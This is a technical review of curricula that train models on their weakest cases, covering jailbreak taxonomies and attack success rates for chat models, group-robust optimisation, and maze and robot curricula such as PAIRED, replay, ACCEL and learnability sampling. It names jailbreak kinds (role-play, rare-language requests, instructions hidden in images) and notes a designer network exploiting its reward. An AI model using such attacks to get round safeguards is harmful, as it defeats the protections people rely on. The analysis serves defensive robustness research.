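# Adversarial Curricula That Target a Model's Weakest Skills, and the Threats They Leave Uncovered

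## Training on weak points, lists of threats, and coverage

In a weakness-driven curriculum, trainers keep measuring where a machine-learning model fails and shift its training towards those weaknesses. Engineers use such curricula for simulated robots, game-playing programs, models that solve mathematics problems, and chat models that users try to trick into harmful answers. The usual alternative is random practice, which draws training cases without regard to weakness (the robotics literature calls it domain randomisation). Many of the cases it draws are ones that the model already handles or that no model could handle. But random practice is simple and needs little extra computation, so a curriculum is worth using only if it gives better results.

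In safety work, the training cases are mostly threats, and someone has to decide what counts as a threat. Developers commonly use a threat taxonomy, a fixed list of categories of attack or failure, to generate, sort or score these cases. Kinds of threat on the list are named categories, and all others are unnamed. A model that has trained heavily on its worst named categories may have become robust in general, or only against what the designers listed and what their tools can produce. Developers can't tell which has happened by testing only on the listed categories.

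### The training loop

The loop has four steps. A generator produces training cases; it may be a random sampler, an editor that alters old cases, or a second model trained as an attacker. The trainers score how badly the model does on each case or group of cases. They then train the model on the cases where it does worst. Finally, they repeat the process, because training has changed the model's weak points.

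Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, applied this recipe to language models that solve mathematics problems. They trained a model on about 12,000 problems and logged its accuracy on each one at every pass. A problem counted as a weakness if accuracy never reached 50% and was trending downwards. The team sorted these failures by topic (algebra, geometry and so on), extracted the concepts behind them, and had a larger model write new problems that recombined the concepts within a topic. Each topic's share of the new problems was proportional to its failure rate, so a topic with twice the failure rate got twice as many. The team then discarded new problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solved, since a problem on which every attempt gets the same result gives this kind of training nothing to learn from. (Learnability, a score used with simulated robots, expresses the same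 preference for middling difficulty.)

After a second round of training with 40,000 new problems, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 56.7% over eight benchmarks. The same model averaged 46.7% when trained for as long on the original problems. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of targeting from the effect of fresh material. A side experiment comes closer to doing so. The team added problems from an existing collection, picked either to match the model's weaknesses or at random, and the matched set gave better results. The model quickly mastered the random problems and then had little left to learn from them.

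In simulated worlds the cases are levels. A level is one training situation, such as a maze layout, that a choice of parameters fixes, and the level space is all the levels those parameters can describe. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, describe the usual way to score them, which is regret: the gap between the best score possible on a level and the score the model gets. For a level $x$ and an agent's policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing actions), with $\pi^*$ the best possible policy,

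$$\text{regret}(x, \pi) = V_x(\pi^*) - V_x(\pi),$$

where $V_x$ is the expected score on that level. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 point and the agent averages 0.3. If the maze is solvable at full score, regret is 0.7. If a wall seals off the goal, the agent scores 0, but so would anyone, and regret is 0. A trainer who ranked levels by raw failure would fill the schedule with impossible mazes. The catch is that nobody usually knows the best possible score, so researchers estimate it, for instance from the highest score the agent has ever reached on that level. Prioritised replay, a common method for maze agents, keeps a store of high-regret levels and returns to them.

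The usual score for chat models and AI agents under attack is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the model misbehave. If 12 of 100 attempts draw out a forbidden answer, the rate is 12%. A model that refuses every request scores a perfect 0%, so evaluations also need to measure usefulness.

### Where a fixed list gets in

Developers can use a list of threats to guide the generator in the training loop. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a model that detects unsafe content and attacks. Its developers built its entirely synthetic training data around a list of 16 kinds of risk and a list of attack types, so threats on neither list can get into the data only by accident.

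Scoring can also leave threats uncovered. Liang and colleagues allocated practice by the failure rate in each topic, and under a rule like that, a failure outside every topic gets no practice. Sorting cases into fixed categories can hide new kinds of case less noticeably. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI agents, includes a quality check in which a judge model must place each attack in the most appropriate category of a predefined taxonomy. The instructions don't cover attacks that fit no category, which is reasonable for checking a benchmark whose cases all came from the taxonomy. In a training loop, a judge following the same instructions would put a new kind of attack in the closest existing category, where nobody would notice it.

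A final test measures robustness to the categories it includes, and it is informative about other threats only to the extent that those categories resemble them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for example, used 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these prompts, 145 were written for the study and the rest came from existing collections. The problem gets worse when developers use one list for both training and testing. The AprielGuard team chose its taxonomy partly because benchmark datasets were available for it. This is sensible, since a developer needs some way to check the product, but it also makes the training and test lists more alike.

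Developers still have reason to keep their lists of threats, because they need categories of some sort to identify a weakness to train on. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which tests models on safety questions in Chinese, found that weak categories differ from model to model and that a single overall rate of unsafe answers can hide which categories are weak.

A level space is also a list, though it looks less like one because it can hold an astronomical number of levels. The grid worlds of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues contain four types of object (balls, squares, keys and doors) in six colours, and a door can be open, closed or locked. That makes 36 distinguishable objects, of which 18 are doors. However the sampler arranges them, no level will contain a slippery floor or a second agent. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states the general rule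 that level-generating methods can prepare an agent for any kind of variation the generator can output.

The size of a training set is a poor guide to its coverage, meaning the share of possible kinds of challenge that it includes. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of attacks on models that read both images and text, has 47,524 samples. A handful of attack methods produced them from 7,826 harmful intents in 10 categories. Running the same methods on the same intents ten more times would add nearly half a million samples but no new kinds of attack.

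Training on a model's failures can even narrow coverage. The SeerRay team's *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that reads text from images of documents, warns that picking only the samples on which the model is unstable can concentrate training on a few patterns. It adds that re-weighting existing samples cannot supply page structures or writing styles that the data lacks. The team therefore runs two generators together, one that makes variants of documents the model got wrong and another that fills gaps in the data whether or not anyone has seen the model fail there.

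### Three tests of generalisation

Saying that an agent works on unseen cases can mean very different things, as an example from the 2021 survey shows. An agent trains in a simulator where either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 1 stays within the training range. A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5 combines values the agent has only met separately. A test at friction 0.2 uses a value outside the training range.

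Threats can be divided in the same way. For example, a taxonomy might name two kinds of attack on a chat model: role-play, where the attacker asks the model to act as a character without scruples, and translation, where the attacker writes the request in a rare language.

- The new-example test uses a role-play script that the model has not seen.
- The new-combination test uses role-play in a rare language.
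- The unnamed-category test uses something else altogether, such as instructions hidden in a picture.

A model has overfit the taxonomy if it passes the new-example test but fails the unnamed-category test. The combination test falls somewhere between the two, and developers can run it only if they can label a case with two categories. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on language-model prompts and defences against them, gives each method every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide the combination.

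The unnamed-category test is very hard, according to the 2021 survey. The survey ranks values that have no natural order and never appeared in training as the hardest case, and finds no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to handle unseen values correctly. Success would require prior knowledge, helpful assumptions built into the model, or adaptation during use. The survey mainly considered agents that started from nothing. A chat model starts from an enormous body of text, which gives it the kind of prior knowledge the survey describes, so the survey's pessimism probably applies less strongly to chat models.

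When a random seed is the only control over a level generator, researchers can vary little besides the number of levels the agent trains on. To hold out one kind of level for the final test, they must first work out which levels are of that kind.

### The worst-group objective and the partial list

The aim of working on the weakest category has a standard mathematical form. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups and choose the model's weights $w$ to make the largest group loss as small as possible:

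$$\min_{w} \; \max_{g \in N} \; L_g(w).$$

Here $N$ is the set of named groups and $L_g(w)$ is the model's average loss on group $g$. For attacks, $L_g$ can be read as the success rate of attack category $g$. The objective protects against changes in the mix of named groups. A weighted average of their losses cannot exceed the largest one, so a bound on the worst group's loss holds for every mixture, even if attackers switch from mostly translation to mostly role-play. The bound does not cover groups outside $N$, because the objective is defined only over $N$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) still poses the problem over "a given collection of groups".

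A model with low training loss can still do poorly even on new examples from the groups it trained on. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with this objective on celebrity photographs until it classified every training image correctly. On new photographs, its accuracy in the worst group was 41.1%. Stopping training early raised that to 88.3%. The network had overfit to the training examples, not to the list of groups, and testing on held-out examples from the same groups is enough to detect this.

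A group on which no model can do well causes a different problem. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) points out that a few outlier groups can make the objective trivial, because the maximum loss then depends on them whatever the model does on the other groups. The impossible maze is an example, and using regret as the objective is one way to avoid the problem.

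Trainers can also form the groups without naming any topics. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics problems by the model's current success rate and put more weight on the groups with high loss. Across three model sizes, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts was 9 to 13% higher, in relative terms, than with uniform sampling. But the pool of about 14,000 problems is fixed, so the method can't measure the model's success rate on kinds of problems missing from it.

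Now let $A$ be the set of all kinds of threat, of which the named ones $N$ are a part. For any model,

$$\max_{g \in N} L_g(w) \;\le\; \max_{g \in A} L_g(w).$$

Apart from sampling error, the worst result over a partial list of threats can never look worse than the worst result over all kinds, because the full set includes everything on the list. The two are equal only if some listed category is at least as bad as every unlisted one. Adding a category to the test can worsen the reported worst case but never improve it, so a team that looks harder for new threats will tend to publish a worse number for the same model.

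A category can be missing from $N$ because its examples are in the training data but unlabelled, or because the data contains no examples of it. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) and *Just Train Twice* (2021) both deal with incomplete or absent labels. *Just Train Twice* also explains a known remedy, which is to minimise the average loss on the worst-scoring fraction of all training examples. If that fraction is about as large as the smallest hidden group, this average is an upper bound on the loss of every hidden group. The bound does not cover categories with no examples in the data.

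### Five attacks, four of them named

An invented example shows how far apart the two sides of the inequality can be. Suppose a chat model faces five kinds of attack. Four are named and succeed 40, 20, 10 and 10% of the time. The fifth is unnamed and succeeds 30% of the time. Targeted training then brings each of the four named kinds down to 8%, and the developer reports that the worst case has fallen from 40% to 8%.

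The true worst case depends on what happened to the fifth kind.

| Unnamed kind after training | Reported worst case | True worst case | Average over all five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls to 15% | 8% | 15% | 9.4% |
| stays at 30% | 8% | 30% | 12.4% |
| rises to 35% | 8% | 35% | 13.4% |

Before training, the reported worst case was correct because the worst attack happened to be on the list. Training weakened the listed kinds of attack until the unlisted kind was worse than any of them. After that, the reported figure was only a lower bound on the true worst case.

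The training still helped in every row, bringing the true worst case below its original 40% and the average over the five kinds below its original 22%. The true worst case would have risen only if the unnamed kind had climbed past 40%. But in the bottom row, the developer's estimate of the remaining risk is too low by a factor of more than four, and an attacker who tries all five kinds will soon settle on the one that works.

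### What practice on weak points might teach

The hope is that such practice teaches a general skill. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, argues that a curriculum that keeps finding levels at the edge of an agent's ability makes the agent markedly more robust on levels it has never seen. An agent can't keep relying on a trick that works on one family of mazes once the curriculum finds mazes where it fails, and after enough rounds the simplest policy that still works may be to navigate properly. Whether this carries over to attacks depends largely on whether different kinds exploit the same flaw. If role-play and hidden instructions both work by switching off the same internal signal that a request is harmful, then making that signal sturdier against one should help against the other, and the unnamed kind in the example falls to about 15%. Jiang's argument requires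 the design space to be expressive enough, and the thesis leaves open how to represent a universal space of tasks.

Sceptics expect the model to learn what the listed attacks look like. *Steering Beyond the Support* raises this concern about defences that adjust a chat model's internal activity while it runs so that it refuses harmful requests. It argues that existing versions rely on a fixed, limited training set and fail on attacks they have not seen, while real attacks keep changing. Nothing in the training loop stops the model from learning to recognise the listed attacks by their appearance. If every role-play attack in training opens with a similar formula, spotting the formula lowers the loss as much as understanding the request would, and it is probably easier to learn. In that case, the rate for the unnamed kind of attack stays at 30%.

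A rise to 35% needs a further mechanism, and two are plausible. Training on a narrow set of cases can erode behaviour that the set does not exercise. A model may also learn that requests without the familiar marks of an attack are safe. The SeerRay team guards against the first problem in its document reader by checking for degradation beyond the targeted patterns, in addition to testing each batch of targeted data on a frozen set of hard documents.

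Both expectations predict the fall to 8% on the named kinds, so the fall doesn't help us choose between them, however large it is. The gains that Liang and colleagues found on competition problems show that practice on weak topics can improve results well beyond the training problems, but the competition problems were still mathematics. To tell whether a model has learned a general skill or only a list, we need to test it on a kind of challenge that was absent from both the generator and the score, and that the trainers did not use to decide when to stop.

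## Maze agents trained on the levels where they fall furthest short

Simulated mazes are well suited to testing what a curriculum leaves uncovered, because researchers choose the parameters that describe a level and can work out which levels training could never produce. Between 2020 and 2022, a few overlapping teams built curricula that target the weaknesses of maze agents. In their approach, called unsupervised environment design, the developer leaves some settings of a world open, such as the positions of the walls, and a program chooses them during training.

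Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed the approach as a remedy for two failures. The first occurs when walls are placed at random on a grid. They rarely form corridors and dead ends, so the agent can often walk almost straight to the goal and learns little about mazes. The second occurs when a hostile designer, a second network rewarded whenever the agent scores badly, places the walls instead. The easiest way for it to earn that reward is to wall off the goal. In the team's experiments, agents trained against such a designer solved mazes no longer than those solved by agents trained on random ones. Hostile design also failed with a simulated hopping robot whose joints the designer could push. Once the team stopped limiting the designer's strength, the robot's score fell to zero and stayed there.

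The team traced both failures to the rule for judging a policy. Suppose a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 on each of five levels, and another scores 100 on four of them and 0 on the fifth. Judging by the average favours the second policy, by 80 to 75, even though it fails a level. Judging by the worst score can also favour the wrong policy. It prefers a policy that scores 0 on both of two levels to one that scores 100 and -1, because 0 is higher than -1. Regret is the gap to the best possible score, and choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest gives the sensible answer both times. In the five-level example, the largest regret is 25 for the first policy and 100 for the second. In the two-level example, it is 100 for the policy that scores 0 twice and 1 for the other.

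### PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), uses a second agent to estimate the best possible score on each newly invented level. It trains three networks together: a designer, a learner (the agent the trainers care about) and the second agent. The mazes have 13 by 13 free cells. Each round goes as follows.

1. The designer places the start, the goal and then up to 50 walls, one at a time.
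2. The learner and the second agent each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program subtracts the learner's average score from the second agent's best score. The difference is the estimated regret.
4. The designer and the second agent receive the difference as reward, and the learner receives its negative.

If the designer walls off the goal, both agents score 0 and the designer gets no reward. Its reward is highest for mazes that the second agent can solve and the learner can't.

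The method also tends to start with easy mazes, because agents score more for reaching the goal quickly. With 250 steps allowed, solving one maze in 25 steps scores 0.91 and solving another in 125 steps scores 0.55. If the learner fails both, the designer earns 0.91 from the short maze and 0.55 from the long one. Once the learner has mastered the short mazes, the designer gets no more reward from them, so it has to build harder ones without anyone having to rank the mazes by difficulty.

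Dennis and colleagues then tested the learner on mazes designed by people. It solved a spiral labyrinth in 40% of trials and a branching maze in 18%. Agents trained against a hostile designer solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes scored 0% on both.

However, the comparison with random practice was uneven. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) noted that the random baseline had placed at most 25 walls per maze, half of what PAIRED's designer could use. When they gave both methods 50 walls, agents trained on random mazes did better than PAIRED's, and after about 500 million steps they solved most test mazes almost every time. A good part of PAIRED's original lead may therefore have come from denser mazes rather than targeting.

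It's also unclear how far the test mazes were from the training levels. Built the usual way, a maze of one-cell corridors that fills a 13 by 13 grid without loops has 49 open cells and 48 openings between them, which leaves 72 wall cells whether the maze is a spiral or a branching tree. If the test mazes follow this pattern, a designer limited to 50 walls could not have built them. But the agent sees only a 5 by 5 patch at a time, and 50 walls are more than enough to fill any such patch, so every view of such a maze could have come up in training even though the full maze could not.

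The designer was never given the test layouts, but mazes of these kinds still influenced training indirectly. The team used a validation set that included a different maze and a different labyrinth to choose settings such as network size and to decide which version of the method to report.

The hopping robot experiment is a cleaner test because the designer could only push the robot's joints, while the team tested it with changed mass and friction. Robots trained with PAIRED performed better than those given hostile training. The team didn't compare PAIRED with random practice, so the result doesn't show whether targeting works better than simply varying the training.

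### The minimax-regret guarantee

PAIRED comes with a mathematical guarantee. If training reaches an equilibrium, the learner has a minimax-regret policy:

$$\pi \in \arg\min_{\pi'} \; \max_{x \in X} \; \text{regret}(x, \pi').$$

Here $X$ is the level space. An equilibrium is a state in which no player could gain by changing only its own behaviour. At equilibrium, the learner's largest shortfall on any level in $X$ is as small as any policy could make it. The proof treats the designer and the second agent as one player whose gain equals the learner's loss, then applies the standard theorem for two-player games of that kind.

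The method does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. Networks that learn against each other can keep shifting indefinitely. Jiang and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their PAIRED runs, where the designer's reward fell as the learner adapted, then rose again when the designer found a new weak spot.

The guarantee also depends on estimating regret correctly. If a maze is solvable but neither agent can solve it, the estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible maze. When the designer and the second agent don't coordinate, Dennis and colleagues could prove only that the learner does at least as well as the second agent on every level, which doesn't help if both fail on the same levels. Other ways of estimating regret also have faults.

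The maximum covers only levels in $X$, so the guarantee does not apply to a level that the chosen parameters can't describe. A worst case over named categories has the same limit. Even inside $X$, an agent whose training stopped before reaching equilibrium can fail on rare levels or pursue the wrong goal.

By a companion theorem, if some policy solves every solvable level, then a minimax-regret policy does too. The theorem requires the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure to be larger than the range of rewards among successes and the range among failures. The reward in the team's mazes doesn't meet this requirement. A success is worth between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed, and a failure is worth 0, so successes can differ by 0.9 while the slowest success beats a failure by only 0.1. Under such a reward, a policy could keep its largest regret low by finishing short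 mazes quickly and giving up on the longest ones.

### Prioritised level replay

Training a designer network is difficult, and good results don't require one. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) leaves the level generator unchanged and changes only which of its levels the agent replays. The method needs a way to reload the same level, such as a random seed, but no control over what the level contains.

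After each attempt, the program scores the level. The agent continually forecasts the points it will still earn, and the score is the average size of the errors in those forecasts. Levels the agent always fails or has mastered score low because its forecasts are accurate. Levels it solves only some of the time produce larger errors and so score higher. The score measures surprise rather than regret, but both favour similar levels.

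The program then picks the next level to replay with probability

$$P(i) = (1 - r)\,P_{\text{score}}(i) + r\,P_{\text{staleness}}(i).$$

$P_{\text{score}}$ depends on a level's rank. The level with the highest score gets weight 1, the next gets 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, and the program divides each weight by the sum of all the weights. $P_{\text{staleness}}$ is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level. This term is needed because scores go out of date. A level that was too hard earlier may now be just right, and the program can update its score only by having the agent play it again. The number $r$ sets the balance between the two terms.

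With three levels and $r = 0.1$, the calculation looks like this.

| Level | Rank weight | $P_{\text{score}}$ | Episodes since last played | $P_{\text{staleness}}$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| B | 1/2 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.18 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

Level C scores lowest but comes up nearly as often as B, because the agent hasn't played it for a while. A kind of level that the generator never makes has no row in the table. It has neither a score nor a staleness, so its probability is zero for every value of $r$.

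The method also has a temperature setting, $\beta$, and raises each rank weight to the power $1/\beta$. The table assumes $\beta = 1$. The main experiments used $\beta = 0.1$, which turns the weights into 1, 1/1,024 and 1/59,049. The probabilities for the same three levels are then about 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. The top level gets almost all the practice, and the other two are chosen mostly because they are stale, which is why C comes up four times as often as B. In the trials, replay improved on uniform sampling only when the rule used both the rank and staleness terms.

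Those trials used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that generate their own levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels they had not seen. On average, agents trained with replay scored 128% of what agents achieved when they drew the same 200 levels uniformly. The gains were statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games and varied widely. In BigFish the score rose from 3.7 to 10.9, while in the game called Maze it stayed at 5.5. A method that alters the images the agent sees reached 130% alone and 176% when combined with replay.

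The Procgen test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so they lay inside the level space. This was therefore a new-example test, and it offers no evidence about performance on new kinds of level.

A side experiment bears on coverage. In a family of mazes with blocked doors, agents that used replay on 6,000 levels did better on unseen levels than agents that drew uniformly from the full set of about 4 billion. The replay rule had no information about difficulty, yet it gradually shifted practice from easy mazes to harder ones. At least within one family of levels, good timing helped more than access to over 600,000 times as many levels.

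### Robust replay

Replay began without a guarantee like PAIRED's. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues supplied one by modelling replay as a game with two teachers: one picks high-regret levels from the store and the other deals out random levels. Let $p$ be the share of training on picked levels and $B$ the range of possible scores. At equilibrium, the agent's worst regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

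$$2B(1 - p).$$

If scores run from 0 to 1 and half the training is on picked levels, the bound on the excess is 1, which guarantees nothing. If 95% of the training is on picked levels, the bound is 0.1. The team showed by example that the excess can be real. In their example, a policy gives up its best results on two difficult levels to do passably on the many ordinary ones that random sampling supplies.

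The excess disappears only at $p = 1$. The team therefore had the agent play each new random level only to get a score, and trained it only on levels that the replay rule picked. In this variant, called robust replay, the agent doesn't learn from half of its attempts. The team also replaced surprise with closer estimates of regret, such as the gap between the agent's best score so far on a level and its current forecast.

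To compare the methods, the researchers trained agents on mazes with at most 25 walls and tested them on eight kinds of maze. They also trained a simulated car on random tracks and tested it on replicas of 20 Formula 1 circuits. The table gives average scores. The maximum is 1 for a maze and just under 1,000 for a lap.

| Training method | Test mazes | Formula 1 circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Random practice | 0.4 | 341 |
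| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| PAIRED with robust replay | 0.4 | 293 |
| Replay | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust replay | 0.6 | 534 |

Robust replay beat both random practice and PAIRED in both worlds. On the race track, PAIRED's designer learned to earn reward from simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent, which inflated the estimated regret. The tracks grew easier as training went on, and the learner ended up unable to drive even the ordinary tracks of the original game.

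Three details weaken the maze result. Robust replay led mainly because random practice with 25 walls rarely produces a real maze, and with 50 walls its lead largely vanished. The methods trained for equal numbers of steps but not equal time, since 250 million steps took about 40 hours on a graphics processor for random practice and 100 hours for replay. The team had also tuned its settings on validation levels from three of the kinds used in the test. These details don't explain the race-track result, where random practice was already fairly good and robust replay still scored 57% more.

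The Formula 1 circuits lay outside the level space, because a training track is a smooth curve through at most 12 control points and no such curve can reproduce a real circuit. The results on these circuits are the strongest evidence so far that targeted practice can carry over to levels the generator could not make. It is harder to judge how far it carried over, because the circuits still had much in common with the training tracks. The car's camera shows only the road nearby, and the random tracks occasionally included hairpin bends and stretches of road running side by side. Real circuits are longer and more intricate, but the tests added no rain, oil or other cars. Jiang and colleagues warned that their methods cannot be expected to transfer if the chosen parameters do not match the setting where the agent will be used.

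### ACCEL

Replay can keep only the levels that random sampling finds. As the agent improves, random sampling finds fewer levels at the edge of its ability, and in a large level space it may almost never find one. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), a method that edits old levels.

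In the mazes, ACCEL starts with empty rooms. After the agent trains on a stored level, the program makes a few random changes to that level, adding or removing walls or moving the goal. The agent plays the edited version without learning from it, and the program stores that version if its estimated regret is high. Over dozens of generations, an empty room can turn into an intricate maze. The method assumes that a small edit to a high-regret level usually produces another high-regret level. Three edits of one maze can look identical from the starting point but require the agent to set off in different directions, which makes it hard to rely on memorised opening moves.

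On the hand-designed mazes, ACCEL's typical success rate was close to 100%, while replay's was below 80%. In one 16-room maze, ACCEL succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 49% for replay and 53% for random practice. The random generator placed up to 60 walls in this experiment, and by the earlier count, some of the test mazes again have slightly more than that.

In a second test, well outside the level space, Parker-Holder and colleagues put the same agents into mazes of 51 by 51 cells. An episode there can last more than 5,000 steps, over ten times as long as in training. ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time and replay's 25%, while all other methods failed. The successful agents had roughly learned to follow the left-hand wall, and robust replay had earlier produced agents that followed the right-hand one.

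Following a wall is a general skill that works in a maze of any size, as long as the walls are all connected, and nobody programmed it in. This supports the hope that an agent under constant pressure will settle on the simplest policy that works everywhere. But wall following is known to fail in some mazes. If the goal sits beside an island of wall detached from the rest, an agent that follows the outer wall can circle forever. The large test mazes all had connected walls, so they could not expose this weakness.

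The team's experiments with a two-legged walking robot came closest to testing agents on a type of challenge that the level parameters left out. In one version, the parameters covered stumps, pits and rough ground but not stairs. After training, the team tested the walkers on each practised obstacle alone, on very hard mixtures of them, and on stairs.

| Test course | Obstacle in the level space? | Replay | ACCEL |
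|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | yes | 4% | 44% |
| Pits | yes | 20% | 61% |
| Rough ground | yes | 23% | 73% |
| Hardest mixtures | yes | 1% | 12% |
| Stairs | no | 2% | 12% |

ACCEL also improved results on stairs, to six times the rate for replay, so its walkers had learned something beyond the listed obstacles. They still fell short of the goal on seven out of eight attempts. Stairs may just be difficult, since the same walkers scored only 12% on the hardest mixtures of obstacles they had practised. Separating newness from difficulty would require the same test with walkers that had trained on stairs for as long. The paper's table also has no row for random practice.

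Results were less encouraging in a small experiment where agents trained briefly on 7 by 7 grids with up to 20 squares of deadly lava. ACCEL did best on levels like those in training, but on a human-designed lava crossing its success rate was 5%, the same as for the better of two versions of random practice.

### A method that provably converges

All these guarantees begin with "if training reaches an equilibrium". Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, argue that PAIRED is unlikely to get there. Both sides are neural networks, and mathematicians have few general results for games in which each side's objective is full of separate hills and valleys. The team simplified one side. In place of a network that draws levels, their adversary is a list of probabilities $y_1, \dots, y_n$ over a fixed set of $n$ levels. For an agent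 with weights $w$, the game becomes

$$\min_{w} \; \max_{y} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \,\text{regret}(x_i, \pi_w) \; + \; \alpha H(y), \qquad H(y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \log y_i.$$

The entropy $H(y)$ is largest when the probabilities are equal, so the added term rewards the adversary for spreading practice over many levels. Without it, the adversary would put all its weight on the level with the highest regret. If two levels have regrets of 0.7 and 0.3 and $\alpha = 0.2$, the adversary does best by playing them 88% and 12% of the time. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, the split approaches 100% and 0%. The term also ensures that the adversary has exactly one best response to any policy, which the proof requires.

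The adversary then adjusts its probabilities much faster than the agent adjusts its weights. The team proved that, under these conditions, training will pass through a policy that small changes to the weights can barely improve, and will do so within a bounded number of steps. This is weaker than the minimax-regret guarantee because a very different policy might still be better, and the good policy may appear partway through training rather than at the end.

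The proof requires a score that is exactly opposed to the agent's reward, such as true regret, which trainers can rarely calculate. It also requires smooth networks, an agent that always has some chance of trying each action, and a fixed, finite set of levels. A level outside that set has probability zero, as in the replay rule.

Monette and colleagues dropped several of these conditions in their experiments because the agents then performed better. They replaced low-scoring levels with new ones during training, used a standard training algorithm, and sometimes scored levels by learnability instead of regret. This practical method beat earlier ones in two of three worlds. In mazes, where the team could calculate true regret, scoring by regret gave by far the best results on the hardest solvable levels. In a more varied grid world, the method beat the earlier ones only when it scored levels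 by learnability, to which the proof does not apply. In the third world, a survival game called Craftax, it roughly tied with another learnability-based method, and the test levels came from the same distribution that random practice uses.

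## Targeted against random practice for robots that navigate and walk

The curricula for maze agents rank levels by an estimate of regret. If the estimate is poor, a curriculum built to find weaknesses may train the agent on levels that don't expose them. The curriculum may also improve the agent too little to justify the extra effort, since robust replay's lead over random practice largely vanished once the mazes had more walls. Researchers have since examined both problems with simulated robots that steer around obstacles or walk over rough ground.

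### What the regret estimates select

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested the estimates on a wheeled robot that must reach a goal without hitting a wall. The robot senses its surroundings only by laser, with a range of 6 metres on a map of 11 by 11 metres. It controls its speed and rate of turn continuously, so even a map with few walls can be hard to navigate.

The team ran its best replay-trained agent on random levels and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate, from almost never solved to almost always solved. It then ran the agent on these levels again and calculated the two usual estimates of regret for each.

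One estimate is the gap between the agent's best score so far on a level and its current forecast of its score. This estimate did not correlate with middling difficulty, and it rose slightly with the success rate. The other estimate counts only the moments when things went better than the agent had forecast. It correlated weakly with middling difficulty, but it was so noisy that mastered levels often ranked alongside useful ones. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the estimates track success rate instead of regret, but on these 2,500 levels they were mostly noise, with a slight lean towards levels the agent could already solve.

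Rutherford and colleagues suspect the agent's forecasts are the problem, because a robot that sees so little of the map can't predict its score well. Poor forecasts could mislead a curriculum. Suppose an agent always scores 1 on one level but forecasts 0.7. On another level it scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and it forecasts 0.8. The first estimate is 0.3 for the mastered level and 0.2 for the half-learned one, so the mastered level gets more practice.

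The levels each method stored for practice confirm the problem. The table gives averages over training. Learnability, explained below, peaks at 0.25 for levels the agent solves half the time.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, best score minus forecast | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Replay, better than forecast | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, best score minus forecast | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
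| ACCEL, better than forecast | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
| Random levels, before any selection | 69% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Levels selected by learnability | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

Replay and ACCEL (the method that edits old levels) filled their stores with levels the agent had already mastered. By this measure, the stored levels were hardly more useful than random ones. In a harder version of the task, where four robots share a map and have to avoid each other, the leading curricula did not beat random practice.

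### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues replaced the regret estimates with learnability, which depends only on the agent's success rate $p$ on a level:

$$\text{learnability} = p\,(1-p).$$

A level's learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the agent solves it and so has a success to reinforce, and $1-p$ is the room left for improvement. A level the agent never solves scores 0, one it solves half the time scores 0.25, and one it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09. Earlier work had shown that, in two simple learning problems, training on the level with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement at each step.

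The team's method, Sampling For Learnability, is simple. For the single robot it works as follows.

1. Draw 5,000 random levels and run the current agent on each of them several times, without training.
2. Calculate the success rate and the learnability of each level.
3. Keep the 100 levels with the highest learnability.
4. Train on those levels for 50 updates, then start again.

The extra runs take little time because a graphics processor can simulate thousands of levels at once and the agent doesn't learn from them. With a slow simulator or a real robot, they could take more time than they save. The method also needs a task with a clear success or failure.

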